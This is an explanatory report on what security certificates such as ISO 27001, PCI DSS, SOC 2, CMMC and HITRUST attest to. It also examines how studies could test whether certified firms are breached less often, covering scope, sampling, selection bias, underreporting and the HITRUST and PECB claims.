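# Do security certifications predict fewer breaches?

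## What a security certificate says and how to read one

A security certificate is an outside party's statement that a firm has met a written security standard. Firms seek one mainly because others want to see it, such as customers about to share payroll data or government departments awarding contracts. German authorities, for instance, require energy providers to submit certificates (Mirtsch 2023, *Adoption of the Information Security Management System Standard ISO/IEC 27001*).

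The best-known of these standards is ISO 27001, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a summary of ISO's yearly count, reports 96,709 valid ISO 27001 certificates covering 179,877 sites. At the end of 2018 there were 31,910 certificates. These counts are rough because they depend on what certifiers report. For example, Kline's *ISO 9001 Certification Number* attributes a drop of 428,000 in the 2023 count for ISO's quality standard to missing reports from China.

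Customers and governments usually want to know how likely a firm is to suffer a breach, meaning unauthorized access to its data or systems, or theft of them. A certificate is evidence about that risk only through what the assessor examined, so it helps to know how certificates are issued.

### From standard to certificate

Certification starts with a standard, a written list of requirements. Many of these are controls, specific protective measures such as prompt patching or a second login factor. The firm sets the scope, meaning the systems, sites and services that the certificate will cover. An assessor, who may be a person or a company, checks evidence from within that scope against the standard. If the evidence is good enough, the assessor or its employer issues a certificate, usually for a fixed period. Some schemes also accept a self-assessment, in which the firm checks itself and signs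 the result.

Assessors rarely look at everything. The rules for bodies that certify management systems, summarized in IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9* (2021), a training document from an accreditation body, list interviews, observation and document review as the main methods. They also oblige the certifier to put a disclaimer in the audit report that the audit rests on sampling. The payment card scheme likewise lets assessors choose between testing everything and testing a representative sample, according to PCI SSC's *Is sampling allowed in PCI DSS v4.x?*

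An assessor who checks a sample of accounts can miss the insecure ones, and an attacker needs only one of them. Suppose one account in twenty at a large firm lacks a second login factor, and the assessor draws 25 accounts at random. The chance that all 25 have a second factor is 0.95 to the power of 25, or about 28 percent. Getting that chance below 5 percent would take a sample of 59 accounts.

A firm can hold a valid certificate while its assessor knows of faults that have not been fixed. Under the rules that IAS summarizes, the firm must close major failings before the certifier grants a certificate, but minor ones can stay open if the certifier has reviewed them and the firm has a plan to fix them.

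### The four main schemes

ISO 27001 is a standard for a management system, meaning the policies, assigned duties, risk assessments and internal audits through which a firm runs its security. Under the current text, which ISO (2022) published jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission, the firm identifies its risks, decides which to accept and picks controls for the rest. It then compares its choice with Annex A, a reference list of 93 controls according to Bright Defense's *ISO 27001*, a vendor's guide. The firm must meet all the management requirements, but it may leave out any of the 93 controls if it justifies the omission in a document called the Statement of Applicability. Two firms with identical certificates can therefore run quite different controls. ISO writes the standard but doesn't issue certificates. The firm picks and pays a certification body, which may be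 accredited (an independent body has confirmed its competence) but need not be. The certificate normally runs for three years, with a surveillance audit at least once in each calendar year between full audits.

PCI DSS, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, applies to businesses that store, process or transmit card data. Its rules are much more detailed than those of ISO 27001. On passwords, for example, ISO 27001 calls for a process for issuing and managing them, while PCI DSS version 4 calls for at least twelve characters and a change every 90 days on systems with no second login factor, as Cloud Security Alliance's *Goodbye PCI DSS 3.2.1, Hello PCI DSS 4.0* explains. The PCI Security Standards Council (PCI SSC), which the big card companies set up in 2006, writes the standard. The card companies enforce it through acquiring banks, which handle card payments for merchants. Mastercard's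 *Site Data Protection Program and PCI* requires a full yearly assessment from merchants with more than six million transactions a year. An outside assessor, a trained internal assessor or, unless the law forbids it, an executive of the merchant can sign the assessment. Most smaller merchants fill in a self-assessment questionnaire, and Mastercard does not require the smallest to send it any proof of compliance. Merchants pay any assessor they engage. Strictly, there is no PCI DSS certificate. According to PCI SSC's *Beware of PCI DSS Compliance Certificates*, the Council accepts only its own forms, chiefly the Report on Compliance and a shorter summary, the Attestation of Compliance.

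SOC 2 is an accountant's opinion about a service provider, such as a cloud host, under rules from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). It too is only loosely called a certificate, and Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* points out that SOC 2 examinations never use the term "compliance" either. The provider describes its system and controls, and its management asserts in writing that the controls meet the AICPA's criteria. A certified public accountant, hired and paid by the provider, then gives an opinion on that assertion. The criteria fall into five groups (security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy), and a report need not cover all five. In a Type 1 report the auditor judges whether the controls are suitably designed on one date. In a Type 2 report the auditor also tests whether they worked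 over a period. For example, a suitable lock on a door might pass a Type 1 examination, but for a Type 2 the auditor would want evidence that staff kept the door locked from, say, January to June. Two 2025 reports, both titled *Type 2 SOC 2*, differ in period and criteria. ANS's, on a British cloud provider, covers twelve months and security only, while ATPI's, on a travel company, covers three months and adds availability. Neither type of report has an expiry date, but customers usually ask for a new one about once a year.

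CMMC, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, is the US defense department's scheme for its contractors. *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes its three levels, which rise with the sensitivity of the government information that the contractor holds. At Level 1, contractors assess themselves every year. At Level 2, some contractors assess themselves every three years, but those with defense-related sensitive information must instead hire an accredited outside assessor every three years. At Level 3, the department's own assessors assess the contractor every three years. At every level, an official of the firm must affirm each year that it still meets the requirements. The department estimates that an assessment costs between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type.

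| Scheme | Who sets the rules | Who checks | Who pays the assessor | How long the result lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 27001 | ISO and IEC | Certification body | The firm | Three years, with yearly audits |
| PCI DSS | PCI SSC; card companies enforce | Outside assessor, internal assessor or the merchant itself | The merchant | Card companies and banks decide; usually one year |
| SOC 2 | AICPA | Certified public accountant | The service provider | No expiry; covers one date (Type 1) or a past period (Type 2) |
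| CMMC | US defense department | The firm, an outside assessor or the department | The firm, when it hires an outside assessor | One year (Level 1) or three (Levels 2 and 3), with yearly affirmation |

Except at the top level of CMMC, the firm being examined chooses and pays any outside assessor. This is normal in auditing and does not make the result false, but it gives the assessor a commercial reason to be easy to work with.

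Cyber Essentials is a British government-backed scheme that covers five basic technical controls. Its cheaper version is a self-assessment that an outside body reviews. HITRUST is a US organization that certifies firms, many of them in health care, against its own control framework. South Korea's ISMS-P is a national certificate that covers both security management and personal data protection.

### Reading a certificate in order

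The scope is the first thing to check, because the rest of the document is irrelevant if the scope excludes the system in question. ISO 27001 certificates often cover only part of an organization, such as the IT department or the data center, as Mirtsch observes. The scope line is usually a sentence or two, so it helps to request the Statement of Applicability as well. In a SOC 2 report, the scope appears in the description of the system. For PCI DSS, *Why a PCI DSS third-party service provider’s AOC is not enough*, from the security firm Integrity360, recommends checking that the legal entity, services and locations on the attestation match the service being bought. A large provider may have a valid attestation for one product and none for another.

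The next thing to check is the date or period. An ISO 27001 certificate should be within its three-year term and name the 2022 edition, since the transition from the 2013 edition ended on October 31, 2025. ISO refers readers to IAF CertSearch, a public database, to check whether an accredited certificate is still valid. A SOC 2 report covers a past period. The period in the report on ANS ends on July 31, 2025, and the auditor expressed no opinion on August. For PCI DSS, PCI SSC (2023) lets the card companies and banks decide how long an assessment stays valid, so the completion date matters more than any expiry date a firm may have printed.

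The schemes differ most in how they report exceptions, the places where a control failed its test. A Type 2 SOC 2 report describes the auditor's tests and their results, according to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), an appendix to Blanco-Best's written statement on cybersecurity in health benefit plans. A reader can see, for example, that the auditor checked 25 departed employees and found two with working accounts. An ISO 27001 certificate has no such section, and open failings appear in the audit report, which the firm can choose whether to show a customer. In a PCI DSS report, a reader can look for the phrase "Not Tested". According to PCI SSC's *What is the role of compliance-accepting entities and assessors*, it means that nobody checked the requirement, whereas an assessor may write "Not Applicable" only after confirming by testing that a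 requirement does not apply. Merchants have an interest in keeping the list of requirements short. GuidePoint Security's *Recent Update to FAQ Regarding SAQ Eligibility Criteria* reports that many merchants and their assessors had relied on PCI SSC guidance to cut the number of requirements in full assessments, until PCI SSC rewrote it in August 2026.

The fourth thing to check is the assessor's name. For ISO 27001, it matters whether the certification body is accredited. ISO says a body without accreditation is not necessarily disreputable, but the reader then has to establish its competence some other way. For SOC 2, the name should belong to a licensed accounting firm. For PCI DSS, it matters whether an outside assessor or the merchant's own executive signed.

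The last thing to check is whether the assessor left out any suppliers. In a SOC 2 examination, management may choose the "carve-out method", which excludes the controls at a supplier, such as the cloud company that hosts the whole service. The report will include the carve-out, often in a paragraph that is easy to skip, and the reader then needs the supplier's own report. PCI DSS requires the customer to check each supplier's compliance status at least once every twelve months, and PCI SSC does not regard a supplier's limited merchant questionnaire as sufficient evidence.

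An invented example shows how important the scope line can be. Larkfield runs payroll for 400 employers and holds an ISO 27001 certificate from an accredited body, valid from March 2025 to March 2028. The certificate's scope is "operation of the Larkfield payroll platform at the Leeds data center". An employer looks up the certificate in the public database, sees that it is valid and signs the contract.

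Every night, however, a script copies the payroll database to a second database, which Larkfield's support team set up with a cloud provider to answer questions about payslips. The copy holds the same names, salaries and bank details, but the support team and its cloud account are outside the certificate's scope. Logging in to the copy requires only a password, and an intruder who has bought a stolen one downloads the records of 60,000 people.

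Everything on the certificate was true. The assessor tested logins in Leeds and found them sound. Arguably, a more curious assessor would have asked where the nightly copy went, since the standard has a control on information transfer and the firm must consider its links to other organizations when it sets the scope. The employer could have found the gap more easily by asking Larkfield for a list of every system that holds its employees' records and comparing the list with the scope line.

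### Three different claims

Larkfield's salespeople might have told the employer that the firm met ISO 27001, that it was secure, or that it was less likely than its competitors to suffer a breach. People treat these claims as interchangeable, but each needs different evidence.

The certificate is direct evidence that a limited set of Larkfield's systems met the standard in the past. It can still be wrong if the sample missed something or the assessor was careless.

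The claim that Larkfield is secure covers the whole firm as it is today, and it means little unless it specifies the attacker. Controls that stop a thief with a list of stolen passwords may do nothing against an intelligence service. A firm may also be well protected without a certificate, and Mirtsch treats firms that apply ISO 27001 without seeking certification as a separate group.

No single firm's certificate can establish that Larkfield is less likely to suffer a breach, because that claim depends on breach rates across many firms. Suppose that in one year 20 out of 1,000 certified firms suffer a breach, compared with 40 out of 1,000 similar firms without certificates. The claim would then be true of certified firms in general, even though 20 of them had lost data. Certification still might not have caused the difference, because the firms that got certified may have been more careful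 to begin with.

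## How to test whether certified firms are breached less often

Comparing 20 breaches among 1,000 certified firms with 40 among 1,000 similar uncertified ones is the right kind of test, but it is harder to run on real firms. Researchers must decide what counts as a breach and which firms are similar, and a poor choice on either can change the result by more than any effect of the certificate.

### What to count

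The share of firms counted as breached depends heavily on the definition of a breach. In the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), an annual survey by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 43 percent of businesses reported a breach or attack in the previous 12 months. Phishing, meaning messages that try to trick staff into giving up passwords or money, affected 38 percent of businesses. Only 3 percent were victims of a cyber crime other than phishing, and 1 percent reported ransomware, where attackers lock up a firm's data and demand payment.

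For a test of certificates, successful unauthorized access within a fixed period, such as one calendar year, is a better outcome than one that includes phishing emails received. The definition should be the same for certified and uncertified firms. Receiving a phishing email is not unauthorized access, and a study that counts it mostly measures how many such emails criminals send and whether anyone at the firm keeps track.

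The researcher also has to choose whether to count breaches anywhere in the firm or only those inside the certificate's scope. The break-in at Larkfield, the invented payroll company, would count only under the first rule, because the copied database was out of scope. Counting only in-scope breaches is fair to the standard, which can't protect systems it wasn't applied to. But the whole-firm count matters more to customers, whose records may be stolen from systems outside the scope.

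Researchers should group firms by their certification status at the start of the period. A firm that holds a certificate on January 1 belongs in the certified group all year, even if the certifier withdraws the certificate after a breach in June. Removing such firms would make the certified group's breach rate look lower than it was.

### Which firms to compare

Large firms suffer more attacks than small ones and are also more likely to hold certificates. In DSIT's survey, 24 percent of small businesses and 48 percent of large ones were victims of cyber crime, including phishing. The British Cyber Essentials scheme had certified 12 percent of the small businesses and 35 percent of the large ones.

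Suppose Cyber Essentials had no effect in a sample of 1,000 small and 1,000 large firms with those rates. The certified group would contain 120 small firms and 350 large ones, and about 42 percent of them would suffer a cyber crime that year. The uncertified group would contain 880 small firms and 650 large ones, and about 34 percent of them would. Certified firms would have a rate more than a fifth higher only because large firms make up a bigger share of that group.

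The remedy is to compare firms of similar size, and the difference then disappears. When several characteristics matter, researchers often match firms one to one. Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios*, started with 102 US organizations that had publicly disclosed a ransomware attack in 2019 or 2020. For each, they found an organization with the same four-digit industry code, no disclosed attack and the closest available number of employees. The alternative is regression, which estimates the contribution of every characteristic at once.

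Size is only a stand-in for exposure, meaning how attractive a firm is to attackers and how easily they can reach it. An online retailer and a gravel quarry with 300 employees each have very different exposure. The adjustment should therefore also account for factors such as industry, online sales and the use of cloud services.

The study should not match firms on the security controls that the certificate requires. If certified firms are safer because they added a second login factor, comparing them only with uncertified firms that also have one would remove the effect the study is meant to measure.

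### Relative risk and the number of firm-years

The relative risk is the breach rate of certified firms divided by the rate of comparable uncertified firms. With rates of 20 and 40 per 1,000, it is 0.5. A value of 1 means no difference, and a value above 1 means that certified firms are breached more often. The two rates should appear next to it, because halving a risk of 4 percent prevents far more breaches than halving a risk of 0.04 percent.

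Even 1,000 firms in each group give only a rough estimate. The usual 95 percent confidence interval around that 0.5 runs from about 0.29 to 0.85, so certified firms could be breached anywhere from 15 to 71 percent less often.

A smaller study could easily miss a real difference. The unit for planning is the firm-year, one firm observed for one year. Select Statistics' *Comparing Two Proportions*, an online calculator, gives the formula for the number needed in each group:

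n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two breach rates. The 1.96 sets a 5 percent chance of finding a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of the expected size. If certified firms have a breach rate of 1 percent a year and others 2 percent, then n = 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0099) / 0.0001, or about 2,300 firm-years in each group. On average, the certified group would have about 23 breaches and the other group about 46.

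Smaller effects need far more data. To detect a fall from 2 percent to 1.4 percent, a study needs about 7,300 firm-years per group. If the study counts any breach or attack, using DSIT's rate of 43 percent, it needs only about 70 firms per group to detect a drop by half. Researchers may be tempted to use this broad definition because a study of 150 firms can then produce a significant result, but that result would mostly reflect phishing emails.

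In practice, 2,300 is a minimum. Following 460 firms for five years gives the same number of firm-years but less information, because one year at a firm resembles the next. Firms also share suppliers, so one intrusion can affect many of them. In April 2026 attackers broke into Canvas, a learning platform with more than 8,000 client institutions, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026). A study that marked every client as breached would count that intrusion thousands of times. Some schemes, such as one that covered only the few developers of advanced AI, would never have enough members for this kind of test.

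### Careful firms and careless firms

Matching firms on size and industry leaves out differences that no database records, such as whether managers care about security. Suppose that certification does nothing to prevent breaches, and that every firm is either careful, with a breach rate of 1 percent a year, or careless, with a rate of 3 percent. Careful firms find certification easier and want it more, so 80 percent of certified firms are careful, compared with a third of uncertified firms.

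The certified firms then have a breach rate of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 percent, and the others have a rate of 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 3 ≈ 2.3 percent. The relative risk is 0.6, so certified firms do have 40 percent fewer breaches. This difference comes from selection, meaning that the firms that seek a certificate already differ from those that do not.

A customer who picks a certified supplier at random has an 80 percent chance of getting a careful one instead of one in three, and it makes no difference to the customer why the careful firms are certified. The certificate is a useful signal as long as the mix of firms holding it stays the same.

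A government that wants firms to be better protected, by contrast, needs to know the causal effect, which is how much certification itself changes breach risk. Suppose there are 1,000 certified firms and 3,000 uncertified ones, with the mix above, and they suffer 84 breaches a year in total. If the government makes all 4,000 get certified, the 2,200 careless firms all have certificates but stay careless, and there are still 84 breaches a year. The breach rate among certified firms rises from 1.4 to 2.1 percent, and customers can no longer use certificates to identify safer firms. Paying firms to get certified instead of forcing them would also change which firms apply.

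One way to get closer to the causal effect of certification is to follow firms from before they certify to after, and compare the change in their breach rates with the change at similar firms that did not certify in those years. Another is to study firms that certified for a reason unrelated to how careful they were, for example because one large customer suddenly required it of all its suppliers. The best test would be a lottery among firms that want a certificate, with the losers waiting a year to certify.

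Selection can also have the opposite effect and make a certificate a bad sign. In the 2000s many websites displayed seals from certifiers such as TRUSTe to reassure visitors about privacy. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared the seals with test results for about half a million popular sites. The results came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board included Edelman. Its automated systems entered a new email address in each site's sign-up form to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the site's downloads on virtual computers to look for spyware.

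Of 924 sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4 percent) turned out to be untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 percent of sites without one, a relative risk of about 2.2. Sites with the seal were still significantly more likely to be untrustworthy after Edelman controlled for traffic and type of site, and also when the comparison included only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail the tests.

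These sites were misbehaving toward their visitors, which is a different matter from suffering a breach, but the mechanism could apply to any certificate that is easy to get. A site with something to hide gains a lot from looking respectable. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' own assessments, took its fees from the sites it certified and, according to a fact sheet that Edelman cites, revoked two certificates in ten years. The early members were reputable. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later measurements, compared with 3.4 percent of the 1,554 certified in January 2006. (Edelman had no test results from the 1990s and had to assume that sites had not changed their ways.)

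A rival seal, BBBOnLine, checked applicants more thoroughly, and only 3 of its 287 sites failed. If its sites had failed at the average rate, we would expect about 7 failures, with 3 or fewer occurring by chance about 7 percent of the time. The stricter seal may have been a good sign, but the sample is too small to be confident.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study when it was still a draft, replying that 12 percent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something first. Both claims are compatible with Edelman's numbers. If 7 percent of TRUSTe's applicants would have been untrustworthy without the process, and the process brought that down to 5.4 percent, then certification improved the sites, but they were still twice as likely to be untrustworthy as the rest. A relative risk above or below 1 therefore doesn't prove whether certification works.

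### Breaches that lead to precautions

Reverse causation, where a breach leads a firm to add protection, is a separate problem. Hajizada and colleagues measured it with their matched pairs. In 2018, before the attacks, both groups used about 2.4 security products on average and covered about 1.5 of the five functions in a widely used US framework (identifying, protecting, detecting, responding and recovering). By 2022 the attacked organizations covered 2.4 functions and the others 1.9, a statistically significant difference. The attacked group also used more products, 6.5 against 5.1, but that difference could be due to chance.

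Firms hire after breaches too. *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches* (Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2022) found that a breach made firms about two percentage points more likely to advertise cybersecurity jobs. The increase was about the same for ads seeking lawyers and public relations staff.

Firms may well get certified as part of cleaning up after a breach. If researchers survey firms on whether they hold a certificate and whether they have ever had a breach, some will answer yes to both because the breach led to the certificate. This will make certification look as if it raises the risk of a breach.

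Gandal, Moore and colleagues, in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, faced this problem in data from an official survey of Israeli firms in 2020 and 2021. Answering was compulsory, and 81 percent of the 2,500 firms responded. Firms reported which of 20 precautions they used and whether they had needed to handle a cyber attack in the past 12 months. Of the 993 firms in the analysis, 46 percent had handled an attack. After adjusting for size, industry, use of cloud services and online business, they found that each extra precaution was associated with a 2.3 percentage point higher chance of an incident.

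The likelier explanations are that firms add precautions after an attack and that firms expecting attacks take more precautions, not that antivirus software attracts hackers. To get around these problems, Gandal and colleagues used an instrument, a variable that is related to the precautions but has no other connection with incidents. In June 2017 Israel's cyber agency published a security guide of more than 140 pages. All 993 firms knew of the guide, and 384 said they had implemented it fully. Gandal and colleagues treat this answer as a sign of vigilance, and reason that vigilant firms probably took precautions before the 12 months that the survey asked about.

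Firms that had fully implemented the guide were 15.4 percentage points more likely to have all six basic precautions (a strong password policy, prompt updates, a second login factor, malware detection, software that the maker still supports, and encryption). The published estimates imply that, after adjustment, these firms were also about 5.8 points less likely to report an incident. If the difference in precautions accounts for the entire difference in incidents, having all six lowers the chance of an incident by 5.8 / 15.4, or about 38 percentage points. For the riskiest firms, those with many employees, high revenue, online sales and cloud services, the estimated chance would fall from 80 percent to 42 percent.

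The change of sign is instructive, but the estimated 38-point fall is much less reliable. Its p-value is 0.09, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of 81 points to a rise of 5. The outcome includes both successful breaches and attempts that the security team dealt with.

The instrument is also questionable because a vigilant firm probably differs from others in ways that the 20 questions miss, such as having staff who actually read the alerts. The method attributes any benefit from these differences to the precautions. In the earlier example, the answer about the guide may only separate careful firms from careless ones. Among firms with all six basic precautions, 47 percent of those that had fully implemented the guide reported an incident, compared with 65 percent of those that had not. Gandal and colleagues explain this by timing, since firms in the second group may have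 added their precautions only after an attack. But the same pattern would appear if vigilance reduced incidents directly. They acknowledge that the instrument is imperfect, because some firms may have implemented the guide in response to an incident, but argue that this makes their estimate too low.

The study covers precautions that firms reported themselves and no assessor checked. It is a reason to think that a certificate could reduce breaches if it got firms to adopt such precautions. Research on certificates has the advantage that certificates are dated, so a researcher can exclude breaches before the date of issue and match firms on whether they had a breach in the years before it.

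### Breaches that nobody counts

These tests assume that the researcher knows which firms were breached. DSIT warns that its figures leave out attacks that firms did not notice or did not want to mention. Of the businesses that noticed an attack, only 40 percent reported their most disruptive breach to anyone outside the firm. Munich Re's *Cyber insurance risks and trends 2024* cites an estimate by Germany's federal police that up to 91.5 percent of criminal cyber incidents go unreported. Tech.co's *48% of Cybersecurity Bosses Have Failed to Report a Cyberattack This Year* describes a survey in which the main reasons for not reporting were fear of reputational or financial harm and fear of a punitive response from senior management.

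If certified and uncertified firms miss or hide the same share of their breaches, the relative risk stays correct, but the study has to be much larger. For example, if one breach in ten is detected and disclosed, true rates of 2 and 1 percent appear as 0.2 and 0.1 percent, and each group needs about 23,500 firm-years instead of 2,300.

Undercounting is worse when certified and uncertified firms record different shares of their breaches, because the comparison then gives the wrong answer. Suppose both groups have a true breach rate of 2 percent. Certified firms, which have to keep and review logs, notice 60 percent of their breaches, and the others notice 30 percent. The recorded rates are 1.2 and 0.6 percent, so certified firms appear to have twice the risk. The error can go in the other direction if certified firms report fewer breaches because they have more to lose by admitting them.

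Public breach records in the United States also have gaps. According to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a nonprofit that collects breach notifications, 36 states require a report to the attorney general or another agency, but only 21 publish the reports they receive. Breaches that affect few people often fall below the reporting threshold. The notifications concern personal information, so a theft of product designs may not appear in them.

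The available breach records need cleaning before they can be used. In the first half of 2026, state agencies and the federal health department published 5,429 filings, which Privacy Rights Clearinghouse reduced to 1,969 separate events. One breach can produce filings in many states, so a study that counted filings would exaggerate the risk of firms with customers across the country. For about a third of the events, the cause is missing from the public record, so it is hard to check whether the certificate covered what failed.

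The Canvas breach shows how incomplete public records can be. It appears in fifteen filings from four states, which confirm about 18,400 affected people. The only much larger figure, 275 million, is the attackers' claim, which a Wisconsin listing repeats. Thirteen institutions filed their own notifications. A researcher who looked up one of the thousands of other schools that used the platform would probably find no filing and record a year without a breach.

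### HITRUST's 99.62 percent

According to the US certifier HITRUST's *2026 Trust Report* (2026), 99.62 percent of HITRUST-certified environments did not report a breach in 2025. An environment is the set of systems within a certificate's scope. HITRUST compares this with surveys in which more than 40 percent of organizations had experienced a breach, and infers that its kind of assurance "materially reduces the likelihood of a breach".

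Taken at face value, 0.38 percent against 43 percent is a relative risk of less than 0.01. No security measure is likely to prevent 99 percent of breaches, and most of the gap comes from differences in counting. HITRUST relies on four surveys. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025) is the previous edition of the British survey. KPMG's *2024 cybersecurity survey* (2024) covers security chiefs at very large companies. Talker Research surveyed executives in cybersecurity and data center roles. Risk & Insurance's *Majority of Business Execs Say Their Company Unprepared for Cyber Threat* summarizes the fourth survey, by the reinsurer Munich Re.

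| Source | Unit | What counts | Period | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HITRUST | Certified environment | Reported breach inside the environment | 2025 | 0.38% |
| DSIT | UK business | Any breach or attack, including phishing | Past 12 months | 43% |
| KPMG | Company with revenue of $1 billion or more | Attack that led to a breach | "Recent" | 40% |
| Talker Research | Executive's company | Data breach | No limit given | 43% |
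| Munich Re, in Risk & Insurance | Respondent's company | Data breach | No limit given | 47% |

Three of the four surveys set no clear time limit for breaches. A steady risk of 5 percent a year adds up to about 40 percent over ten years, so the yearly rate can still be fairly low even if many companies have had a breach at some point. DSIT's survey covers a single year, but it counts phishing emails. Even in the Talker Research survey, only 14 percent said their company had been successfully hacked.

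HITRUST also collects breach reports differently from surveys. Its contracts oblige certified firms to report breaches in the certified environment, and its staff search public sources for breaches that firms haven't reported. For its most thorough certificate, which makes up about two thirds of the total, the outside assessor must also ask about breaches after one year. Most schemes check less. But a firm still has to notice a breach and admit it to the organization that certifies it, while an executive answering a survey has little to lose by being frank.

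The closest British figure is the 3 percent of businesses that suffered a cyber crime other than phishing within a year. Compared with that, HITRUST's 0.38 percent gives a relative risk of about 0.13. But HITRUST's figure covers only the certified part of each firm, while the British figure covers whole firms. If the certified environment accounted for a fifth of a firm's total risk, 0.38 percent inside it would correspond to 1.9 percent for the whole firm. The relative risk would then be about 0.6, the same as in the example where the certificate did nothing. In HITRUST's favor, the right comparison rate for its clients is probably higher than 3 percent, because most British businesses are tiny and larger firms suffer more attacks.

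HITRUST also reports that none of the 50 largest health care breaches in the federal government's 2025 records happened in a certified environment. The strength of this evidence depends on how much of the sector HITRUST certifies. If certified environments made up 2 percent of the places where such a breach could happen, there would be about a 36 percent chance of finding none among the 50 even if certification had no effect.

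HITRUST's reported breach-free rate rose from 99.36 percent in 2022 to 99.62 percent in 2025. Comparing HITRUST's own figures over time avoids some of these problems, but breaches this rare make trends hard to establish. A study would need about 11,800 environments in each year for an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the breach rate from 0.64 to 0.38 percent. The comparison is also complicated by a change in the mix of certificates, as 68 percent of new customers chose the entry-level one in 2025, up from 48 percent in 2023.

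HITRUST is better placed than most certifiers to run a proper test, because every assessment goes through its own platform. It could ask applicants about breaches in the year before certification, count breaches in the year after by the same rules, and collect the same data on firms that started an assessment but never finished it.

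## ISO 27001 and Cyber Essentials: what the figures show

As of late 2026, no published study seems to compare breach rates at firms certified to ISO 27001 with those at similar uncertified firms. This gap is surprising because the standard has almost 97,000 valid certificates, and a few thousand firm-years in each group could be enough to detect a halving of the risk. Researchers have mostly measured share prices, which are much easier to obtain than breach data. Cyber Essentials, the simpler British scheme, has an outcome figure based on insurance claims, but the government has published little more than the headline percentages.

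### Looking for an ISO 27001 breach rate

One obstacle is finding out which firms are certified. Malliouris and Simpson (2019) report in *The stock market impact of information security investments* that certification bodies are generally reluctant to release this data for competitive reasons. For their work on ISO 27001, they used a public directory from the accreditation body for Australia and New Zealand, which yielded only 84 certifications of listed companies.

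In their review of earlier research, Gandal and colleagues mention two studies of ISO 27001, neither of which counts breaches. Malliouris and Simpson studied share prices, and Øyvind Toftegaard measured the technical security of Norwegian electricity grid operators. According to Toftegaard's staff page at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, certification had a significant positive effect for small operators, while the results were inconclusive for medium-sized operators and showed signs of a negative effect for large ones.

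One speculative explanation is that small operators had nobody in charge of security until they sought the certificate, while large ones already had specialists, for whom it added paperwork. Norway has few large grid operators, so the negative result could also come from a handful of companies.

The data for a proper test may already exist. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) follows medium and large businesses and high-income charities over several years, and asks which standards they adhere to and what incidents they have had. The published analysis mainly examines how incidents change precautions. Organizations that had suffered a damaging incident other than phishing before their first interview gained the full set of Cyber Essentials controls by the second interview at 2.5 times the rate at which they lost it. Among those with no incident, the ratio was 1.1.

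Adherence to a standard (ISO 27001 or either level of Cyber Essentials) followed a different pattern. The ratio was 1.6 after a damaging incident and 1.5 after none, a difference that is not statistically significant. So British organizations seem to respond to a damaging incident by adding protection, but not by seeking certificates. If so, reverse causation is less of a problem for a study of certificates than for a study of controls. This evidence is indirect because the survey records adherence, and some organizations that adhere to a standard may never have been certified.

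Differences in reporting could still distort a comparison. S&P Global (2026), a financial data company, scored the security management of 11,765 listed companies based on what they disclose, including any certifications. On average, companies that reported at least one breach scored higher than those that reported none, and companies that disclosed nothing about breaches scored lowest. S&P Global warns against inferring causation from this. The most likely explanation is that better-run firms notice and publish more of their breaches, and certified firms would probably look worse than others in public disclosures for the same reason.

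### The argument from the largest breaches

PECB, a company that sells ISO 27001 training and certification, says in *No ISO 27001 certified companies among largest data breaches 2014 2015* that none of the companies with the largest breaches of those years held a certificate at the time. It concludes that firms should get certified to reduce or eliminate breaches.

As with HITRUST's claim about the 50 largest health care breaches, certified firms may be missing from the list by chance. Very few firms were certified in 2014, about 24,000 worldwide by PECB's own count. *ISO Survey 2014*, from the Spanish certifier AENOR, gives the same total across 109 countries. Many of the record breaches of the time were at American companies, such as Home Depot and Anthem, and certificates were especially rare in the United States. In 2015 Japan had 8,240 certificates and India, in third place, had 2,490,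 according to the vendor IT Governance USA, which ranked the United States lower.

If certification had no effect and 5 percent of the firms large enough to suffer a record breach were certified, there would be a 46 percent chance that a list of 15 such breaches included no certified firm. If 10 percent were certified, the chance would still be 21 percent.

PECB also says that some of the breached companies had implemented ISO 27001's requirements without being certified. It treats this as a reason to hire an independent certifier, but the breaches could equally mean that the standard failed to protect firms that followed it. PECB can't tell which, because nobody had checked how well those companies complied.

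A list of breached firms can help show whether certified firms have a lower risk of breach if the researcher also knows how common certificates are among comparable firms that were not breached. Suppose 4 of 40 breached firms held a certificate. If 10 percent of comparable firms without a breach were also certified, certified firms had the same risk as the others. If 25 percent were, certified firms had about a third of the risk. Pandey's Finnish bachelor's thesis, *A meta-analytical evaluation of ISO 27001's control domains* (2025), compares certified and uncertified organizations across 40 major breaches from 2014–2015 and 2019–2024. All of the organizations were breached, so the comparison may show which controls failed, but it can't give a breach rate for either group.

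### Share prices and profits

Most of the quantitative research on ISO 27001 measures how investors react to it. The usual method is an event study. The researcher estimates how a company's shares normally move with the market, uses that to predict their return on the days around the certification, and subtracts the prediction from the actual return to get the "abnormal return". For example, a subsidiary of the outsourcing company Capita renewed its Cyber Essentials certificate on December 6, 2017. Based on the market's movement that day, Malliouris and Simpson predicted that Capita's shares would rise by 0.04 percent. The shares rose by 0.79 percent, so the abnormal return was 0.75 percent.

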